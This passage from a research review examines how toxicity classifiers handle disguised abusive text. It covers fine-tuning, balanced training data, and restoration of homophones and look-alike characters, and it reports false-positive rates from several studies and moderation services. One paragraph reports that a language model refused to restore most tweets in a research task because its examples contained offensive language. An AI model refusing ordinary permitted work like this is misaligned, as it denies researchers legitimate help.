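GPT-4o-mini may not have anything like a single toxicity score inside it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, describes signal detection theory as a way to measure performance, not a model of how language models work. The theory can show that tuning changed the balance between missing toxic text and flagging harmless text, but not which internal process changed.

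The assumption of equal spread is more doubtful. Cacioli tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on trivia questions and compared the scores they gave to correct and incorrect answers. The scores for correct answers were more spread out in all 42 test conditions, and the spread for incorrect answers was generally 0.52 to 0.84 times as large.

If toxic texts likewise have more varied scores than benign ones, lowering the threshold catches fewer additional toxic texts. With ratios of 0.52 to 0.84, the lower threshold alone would have raised the detection rate for split characters from 59% to between 83% and 92%, instead of the 95% given by the simple calculation. The threshold would then account for 24 to 33 of the 39 points gained. It would still be the larger cause, but tuning would have improved discrimination more than the simple calculation suggests.

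For emoji, whether tuning improved or worsened discrimination depends on the assumed spread of the scores. Discrimination improved if the spread of the benign scores is less than about 0.72 times that of the toxic ones. We can't tell from the published rates whether it is, because they cover only one threshold for each tuned model. Finding out would require varying the threshold and recording both error rates at each setting.

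A more serious problem is that only the toxic texts in the calculation were disguised. A classifier that just flagged altered spelling would have an extremely high d′, and some of the improvement in the table may come from this. That applies to the two prompts as much as to tuning, so CA-CoT's 3.79 may overstate how well it separates toxic from harmless text when both are disguised.

This problem affects the threshold shift less, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from plain benign text, and its rise from 2.7% to 30.6% doesn't depend on any assumption about bell curves.

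GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Models that already read most disguised text correctly have less to learn from ten examples, but training that makes them more likely to answer "toxic" could still affect their answers to ordinary text.

### What tuning would cost on a platform

Suppose that a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are toxic and disguised with split characters. The other 99,000 are plain and benign. If each set-up kept its rates from the CNTP test, the results would be:

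| Set-up | Toxic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 590 | 2,683 | 18% |
| Tuned on ten examples | 981 | 30,284 | 3% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 871 | 3,950 | 18% |
| CA-CoT | 973 | 3,119 | 24% |

Tuning would catch 391 more toxic posts and wrongly flag about 27,600 more harmless ones, or about 71 for each additional toxic post. CA-CoT would catch nearly as many toxic posts and wrongly flag about a tenth as many harmless ones.

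If moderators spent 30 seconds reviewing each flagged post, the original model would give them about 27 hours of work and the tuned model about 260. If the platform instead used the tuned model to remove posts automatically, it would delete almost a third of its harmless posts.

Tuning looks better where disguised abuse is more common. The tuned model would match the original model's precision of 18% if about 6.4% of posts were toxic and disguised, instead of 1%. The share could be that high among posts that users have reported, for example. A platform could also send the tuned model only posts with unusual spelling, but its false-positive rate on harmless posts of that kind is unknown. If the model has learned a spelling rule, the rate will be higher than 31%.

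The example leaves out the plain toxic posts that real platforms also receive, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many of those the tuned models catch. The benign sentences in CNTP come from a collection of posts about sensitive subjects such as race, gender and sexuality, so posts about dinner or football would probably attract fewer false flags, both before and after tuning. The ratio of false flags after tuning to those before matters more here than the exact totals.

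An operator could notice a shift this large without labelling any posts, by running both models on the same sample of ordinary posts. In the example, the original model flags 3.3% of all posts and the tuned model flags 31.3%. Since only 1% of posts are toxic, most of the extra flags would have to be wrong.

Iqbal and colleagues use a related measure, a model's average predicted probability for each label, which they call its implicit prior. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, the untuned models' average predictions put 23 to 27 percentage points of probability on the wrong labels. On one of their tests of sorting customer requests, the figure was at most about 3 points. A model can therefore favour one label before any tuning, so the useful check is how much tuning changes the share of posts it flags. Tuning could still do harm even if that change is small, because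 new false flags could replace old ones or fall mainly on one group of users.

### Over-flagging in deployed systems

Commercial moderation services also flag a lot of harmless text, and tuning on a few examples need not be the cause. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets: ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities), Civil Comments (longer online comments), HateXplain (short posts) and SBIC (text focused on stereotypes and implied hate). The table gives the false-positive rates.

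| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

Several of these rates are higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini's. They aren't estimates for everyday posts, because the datasets contain many texts about groups that are often abused. The labels are also disputable. All five services flag more than 40% of the texts labeled benign in HateXplain, so many people would probably call some of those texts toxic.

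Part of the problem is where the services set their thresholds. On Civil Comments, Google's service missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments but flagged 58.4% of the benign ones, much as the tuned GPT-4o-mini did. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the benign statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet it scored a hateful statement higher than a benign one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

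Thresholds are only part of the explanation. Amazon's service caught 91.9% of the toxic comments in Civil Comments and flagged only 7.5% of the benign ones. Google's service was much worse at ranking toxic comments above benign ones, and changing its threshold would not have fixed that.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services also relied on individual words, often treating the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. In the clearest case, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic. Only half were, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 benign ones. All five services also tended to flag insults that a group has reclaimed and replies that object to hate speech.

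Treating a group's name as evidence of hate resembles the suspected rule that odd spelling is evidence of toxicity. Both features are common in toxic training examples but also appear in harmless text. Hate speech often names the groups it targets, and altered spelling is common in a set of disguised insults because the researchers put it there. The audit did not test disguised spelling or examine how the providers trained their systems. Its results are also more than two years old, and the services may have changed.

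More recent evidence about Meta is less precise. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, June 2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported Meta's statement that AI already did half of its content review.

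In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that these systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their complaints, including that some remaining moderation teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff and that users found it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. The employees gave no error rates, so their account shows that people inside the company see wrongful removals as a problem, but not how common such removals are.

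Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. If both figures hold, the systems have become better at telling violations from harmless content, rather than merely lowering the threshold for flagging it.

But 13% is a relative figure, so if human reviewers were wrong in nine of every hundred removals, a 13% reduction would leave about eight. Meta's statement also gives no results by language. An average dominated by English posts could improve while wrongful removals increased in smaller languages, where the employees said the systems had particular trouble. Neither side mentioned disguised spelling or said how Meta had trained the systems, so we can't tell from the reports whether tuning on too few or one-sided examples contributed to the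 mistakes.

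## Training data and text recovery that limit false flags

Developers have two main ways to catch more disguised insults without flagging more harmless text. They can train the model on harmless text with the same disguises, or use a program to restore the original spelling before the model classifies the message. Few studies of either method report how often the model flags harmless text.

### Why harmless text should be disguised too

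Suppose a training set has 500 toxic texts, all disguised, and 500 benign ones in ordinary spelling. A model could label them all correctly by flagging odd spelling, without learning anything about insults. If half the toxic texts and half the benign ones are disguised, that rule is right only half the time, so the model has to learn something else to fit the labels.

To limit false flags, Kang and colleagues disguised DynEscape's benign texts as well as its toxic ones. But they did not train a comparison model without disguised benign texts, so their results don't show how much this helps.

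Odd spelling on a real platform is usually only weak evidence of toxicity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic and 30 of those are disguised with odd spelling, while 5% of the 9,900 harmless posts contain puns, slang or typing errors. Of the 525 oddly spelled posts, only 30 are toxic, or about 6%. If every oddly spelled text in the training set is toxic, the classifier is trained as though the figure were 100%.

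A lack of benign examples can cause over-flagging even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish classifier with five categories of harm and chose its thresholds on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts were labelled "crime". With those thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Choosing new thresholds on data with plenty of safe text fixed this, but the classifier then caught fewer of the benchmark's harmful prompts.

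No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of disguised benign examples in training. Such an experiment would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same disguised toxic texts, adding plain benign texts for one copy and an equal number of disguised benign texts for the other. It would measure each copy's false positives on plain and disguised benign text. The studies below change several things at once, so they give only indirect evidence.

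### Matched sentences in Korean

KOTOX has the most carefully matched training data. Lee and colleagues started with 7,555 pairs of Korean sentences, each with a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart, and kept 2,294 after experts checked them. They disguised each pair three times, using two, three or four kinds of alteration, and applied the same rules to both sentences. Each entry therefore has four texts:

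| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Original neutral sentence | Same sentence, altered |
| Toxic | Original toxic sentence | Same sentence, altered by the same rules |

A classifier can't predict a sentence's label from its subject or from the presence of a disguise. The training set has 5,505 entries, the validation set 687 and the test set 690. All are multiples of three, which suggests that Lee and colleagues kept the three versions of each pair in the same set. If so, no test sentence is a differently disguised version of a training sentence.

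They fine-tuned three small classifiers on the plain sentences, the disguised ones or both. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training data | HateBERT: plain | HateBERT: disguised | RoBERTa: plain | RoBERTa: disguised | XLM-R: plain | XLM-R: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Plain sentences | 76.7 | 65.9 | 91.9 | 70.0 | 95.1 | 53.7 |
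| Disguised sentences | 77.2 | 71.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |

The choice of training data made the largest difference for XLM-R, a multilingual model already trained to detect toxicity. Training on plain Korean raised its score on plain text to 95.1 but slightly lowered its score on disguised text, to 53.7. Training on disguised sentences raised both scores, to 96.3 on plain text and 89.6 on disguised text.

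F1 does not directly measure the false-positive rate, but a high score puts an upper limit on it. Half the test sentences are toxic, so an F1 of 96.3 means the false-positive rate on plain text was at most about 8%, even if every mistake was a false flag. That is far below the 31% that GPT-4o-mini reached after tuning on ten examples. On disguised text, an F1 of 89.6 allows a false-positive rate of up to about 23%, so the model could still flag many harmless sentences with altered spelling.

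The balanced labels may explain why XLM-R did better than the tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the two experiments also used different languages and benign sentences. KOTOX has thousands of training examples instead of ten, and XLM-R is a small classifier built for this one task, not a general language model. Training XLM-R on KOTOX's disguised toxic sentences and plain neutral ones would help to separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not try it.

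Their analysis of HateBERT's errors suggests that some disguises remain hard to detect even after balanced training. The model mislabelled 27% of sentences with sound-based changes and 36% of those with added hearts, brackets or other symbols. Each sentence has at least two kinds of alteration, so these figures don't show the effect of any one kind alone. They also include both missed insults and false flags.

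### A trade-off that balanced data did not remove

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports the rates of both misses and false flags for its Russian-language model, which was trained on both safe and unsafe disguised text. A program disguised about 47,000 of the 464,092 training examples, and 58.5% of the full set is safe.

The developers disguised a set of test requests in eight ways. The fairest comparison is with the plain versions of the same requests:

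| Test requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Disguised | 13.9% | 12.3% |

Disguise made false flags between two and three times as common. The increase would be almost ninefold if measured against the 1.6% false-positive rate on the larger set of plain requests, but that set includes thousands of other harmless requests that were evidently easier to classify.

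The model flagged 26.2% of harmless requests altered to look like Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, its worst result on harmless text. This common mistake turns привет ("hello") into "ghbdtn".

The developers added data in six rounds and changed the training method once, but no mixture of data removed the trade-off between catching disguised harmful requests and not flagging disguised harmless ones. They changed other things between rounds, so the results don't show what effect the disguised harmless examples had. The trade-off could also come from the model's small size (0.6 billion parameters). In the same comparison, this model flagged 13% of the disguised harmless requests and missed 13% of the harmful ones, while the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 5% and missed 15%.

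Another method, which requires no labels, trains a model to give the same answer to different versions of a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applies this to paraphrases instead of disguised spelling. Pinneri and Louizos calculated a target score for each group of paraphrases and trained six safety classifiers to give every version that score.

Using the average score as the target made the classifiers very consistent, but largely by pushing all their scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety test fell slightly. A more cautious target, which accounted for the spread of the scores, made the classifiers somewhat less consistent than the average did but raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average.

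The same method could link "ch0colate" to "chocolate", but consistency alone would be a poor measure of success because a model that flagged every message would be perfectly consistent. Pinneri and Louizos report accuracy on the safety test, which doesn't show how many harmless texts the classifiers flagged.

### Continual training against new disguises

Balancing a training set with disguised benign examples may keep a model from learning a shortcut, but it can still leave the model unprepared for new disguises. When Kang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on one of DynEscape's nine alterations, it did well on that one but worse on almost all the others, and no better than chance on many of them.

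Training on each new disguise as it appears creates another problem, because the updates can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. ContiGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues propose, tries to prevent this in three ways:

- **Added interpretation.** GPT-4o-mini writes what the altered text might mean and lists possible signs of toxicity. The classifier combines this with the text itself.
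- **Selective learning.** The program finds features that push the scores for "toxic" and "benign" in the same direction, so they don't help to separate the two. It trains the classifier to treat these features as neutral, then lets it relearn them.
- **Stored examples.** A few texts from earlier disguises stay in the training data. The program also penalizes changes in how the classifier represents them.

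Kang and colleagues introduced the nine alterations one at a time, in four different orders. The table gives average accuracy after one, three and nine alterations.

| Training method | After one | After three | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alteration in turn, no protection | 84.2% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| GEM, the best earlier method at the end | 83.9% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| All data together | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
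| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 87.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without GPT-4o-mini's interpretations | 83.1% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

ContiGuard retained most of what it had learned. At every stage, more than 80% of the features that had mattered most for earlier disguises were still among the most important. Removing the stored examples lowered performance by about two percentage points by the final stage.

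GPT-4o-mini's interpretations made a larger difference. Without them, ContiGuard did worse than a classifier trained on all the data together. The full system's small lead over that classifier therefore seems to come from the interpretations, which the classifier apparently didn't have.

In one example, a version of the system without GPT-4o-mini flagged an insult written with look-alike characters, but missed the same insult after later training on inserted characters. The full system still caught it because GPT-4o-mini had identified the hidden word. The version without GPT-4o-mini is much faster, at about 220 texts a second, so an operator has to choose between speed and some of this protection.

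The disguises in the training data can also be too heavy. ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate, whose spellings come from real users, when Kang and colleagues trained it on roughly 20% to 60% of DynEscape instead of all of it. They suggest that training less on DynEscape's heavy disguises makes it easier to adapt to milder ones.

They report only accuracy, so the effect on harmless text is unknown. An accuracy of 86.5% on this test, where half the texts are toxic, could mean a false-positive rate from zero to 27%. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions could also cause false flags, because it is told to look for signs of toxicity in every text, including harmless ones.

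### Restoring Chinese homophones

If a program restores disguised words before the text reaches the classifier, the classifier needs no training on disguised text. But the program can also change words that nobody disguised. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem and shows how a second step can reduce it.

The C²TU method needs a list of toxic words in their usual spelling and a homophone graph. The graph is a network that links every pair of characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone, and many pairs of near-homophones.

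**Matching** compares each stretch of the message with every toxic word of the same length and records a possible disguise if each character is linked to the corresponding character in the toxic word. This finds most homophones but also many ordinary words, such as 干净 (*gān jìng*, "clean"), which matches 杠精 (*gàng jīng*, "troll") because the two differ only in tone and in the ending *n* or *ng*. Toxic words of one character produce even more false matches, because every character that sounds like them becomes a match.

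**Filtering** uses a language model to test whether each replacement suits the sentence. The program calculates the probability of the sentence with the original word, P(original), and with the toxic word, P(replacement). It accepts the replacement only if

log P(replacement) − log P(original) > 0.

"Please keep the kitchen clean" is much more probable than "Please keep the kitchen troll", so the program should keep "clean". If several replacements pass, it makes the one with the largest gain, recalculates the gains of the others in the new sentence, and repeats until none passes. A correct replacement can therefore provide context for the next one.

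Ma and colleagues tested the method on the homophone sentences in ToxiCloakCN. The table shows character counts, and the last column is calculated from their published totals.

| Method | Disguised characters found | Precision | Other characters wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 92.7% | 11.4% | 19.2% |
| Matching, then BERT filter | 59.5% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Matching, then Baichuan2-7B filter | 69.1% | 91.0% | 0.2% |

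Without the filter, almost nine in ten changes were wrong. The published sentence scores imply that matching alone altered at least about 90% of the sentences with nothing to restore. The better filter removed about 99% of the wrong changes, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct matches.

Matching alone did far better on a second dataset, based on COLD, where its precision was 86.5%. The list for that test had only 115 toxic words, compared with 387 for ToxiCloakCN. Which words are on the list probably matters more than how many there are, because a single short word with a common sound can match a lot of harmless text.

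These figures don't show what share of harmless messages a platform would flag. If wrong changes fell at random, a 0.2% rate per character would affect about 5% of 30-character messages. The true share of affected messages could be lower because several wrong changes often fall in the same word. A wrong change also doesn't always cause a false flag, since the method only restores text and another classifier decides whether it is toxic. But each wrong change inserts a word from a list of toxic words, so it could easily cause one.

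Even restoring disguised text correctly can cause a false flag. Many of ToxiCloakCN's inoffensive sentences contain swearwords, and classifiers often treat swearing as a sign of abuse. A classifier might miss a disguised swearword in a friendly message, then flag the message once the program restores the word.

The test also favours the method, because the dataset's program used a list of toxic words from the same source to select which words to disguise. New slang would be missing from the list, and C²TU doesn't handle split characters or emoji. Three raters found no remaining disguise in 89% of 200 restored sentences, but this measure doesn't penalize harmless words that the program changed unnecessarily.

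Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk to legitimate speech and say that platforms using the method should have people review every flagged message. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games, proposes a similar matching step, which would convert posts to pinyin and look for matches with known vulgar terms before classification. The proposal includes no figures for how this matching would affect harmless posts, but C²TU's results suggest that it would need a filter.

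### Restoring look-alike characters

A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", but standard Unicode normalization leaves it unchanged because Unicode defines the two as different letters. A program can instead use a table of symbols to replace, but many of those symbols also have ordinary uses.

*thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxicity in game chat, has a table of replacements that includes changing 1 to "i", 4 to "a" and 5 to "s". This would restore "n1ce" correctly, but it would also turn a player's "455 gold" into "ass gold". Górski and colleagues reduce this risk by protecting numbers, web addresses and email addresses before restoring the rest. With their method, disguising text changed 3.0% of predictions instead of 8.7%. That figure combines changes from toxic to safe and from safe to toxic, so it doesn't show the effect on safe text.

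*The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) uses language models instead of a fixed table to recover text. In the indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with a blank and a model fills the gaps. In the direct method, the model also selects which characters to replace. The prompts for both methods include a few worked examples.

The indirect method's blanks discard information that the direct method keeps. If the first letter of "cool" is a look-alike, the indirect method gives the model "_ool", which could also be "fool". A genuine Russian or Greek word would become a row of blanks, and the model might invent an English word to fill them. On 700 real tweets, GPT-4o-mini's direct restorations had an average similarity of 0.89 to versions restored by people, where 1 is identical. The indirect restorations scored 0.75, and the unrestored tweets scored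 0.53.

Cooper and colleagues then ran four hate-speech detectors on the tweets. They report accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that about 40% of the tweets were hateful. The approximate false-positive rates in the table follow from those figures.

| Detector | Original tweets: hate caught | Original tweets: false positives | Restored by GPT-4o-mini: hate caught | Restored by GPT-4o-mini: false positives | Restored by people: hate caught | Restored by people: false positives |
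|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 83% | 40% | 83% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 84% | 39% | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 16% | 49% | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| 4 | 16% | 11% | 75% | 37% | 78% | 37% |

Restoration more than tripled detector 4's false-positive rate. But the rate was the same when people restored the tweets, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes can't be the main cause. The detector had flagged few of the original tweets, toxic or harmless, probably because it couldn't recognize the disguised words. Once the words were restored, it made the same mistakes it would have made on plain text. Restoring the spelling can therefore increase false flags even if every word is correct, so an operator may also need to improve the detector or raise its threshold.

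Training the detectors on similar tweets reduced both missed hateful tweets and false flags. Cooper and colleagues divided the 700 tweets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. Without restoration, the trained detectors caught 59% to 89% of the hateful tweets and flagged roughly 6% to 9% of the others. With GPT-4o-mini's direct restoration, they caught 90% to 94% of the hateful tweets and flagged roughly 4% to 7% of the others.

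Without text restoration, all four detectors flagged fewer harmless tweets after fine-tuning on about 560 tweets with look-alike characters, most of them not hateful. Fine-tuning on disguised text therefore doesn't have to cause over-flagging. But the experiment had no comparison training set without disguised harmless tweets, and it did not measure false flags on ordinary tweets.

Language models can also introduce problems when they restore disguised text. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini both sometimes censored swearwords with asterisks, so the words were still disguised. When given one set of worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused to restore up to 95% of the tweets, apparently because the examples contained offensive language. GPT-4o-mini never refused in the same tests.

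It isn't clear whether developers should restore disguised text in the training data as well as in new inputs. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, found that cleaning the training data removed useful examples of disguise, so training on raw text and cleaning only new inputs worked better. Cooper and colleagues got their best results by restoring both. The results may differ because the fixed program used in *DeBERTa-ConPara* misses some disguises, which the detector still has to recognize, while the GPT-4o-mini model used by Cooper and colleagues may have missed fewer.

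Restoration is harder when a sentence combines several disguises, as in KOTOX. Lee and colleagues gave models disguised neutral sentences and scored the restored versions from 0 to 100 by how much their character strings overlapped with the originals. GPT-4.1 scored 41.8 without examples and 52.6 with five, while native speakers scored 82.1. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's score from 15.3 to 36.3 on these sentences and from 11.4 to 22.0 on real disguised reviews. Lee and colleagues did not run a toxicity classifier on the restored sentences, so the scores don't show how often a bad restoration would make a classifier flag harmless Korean.
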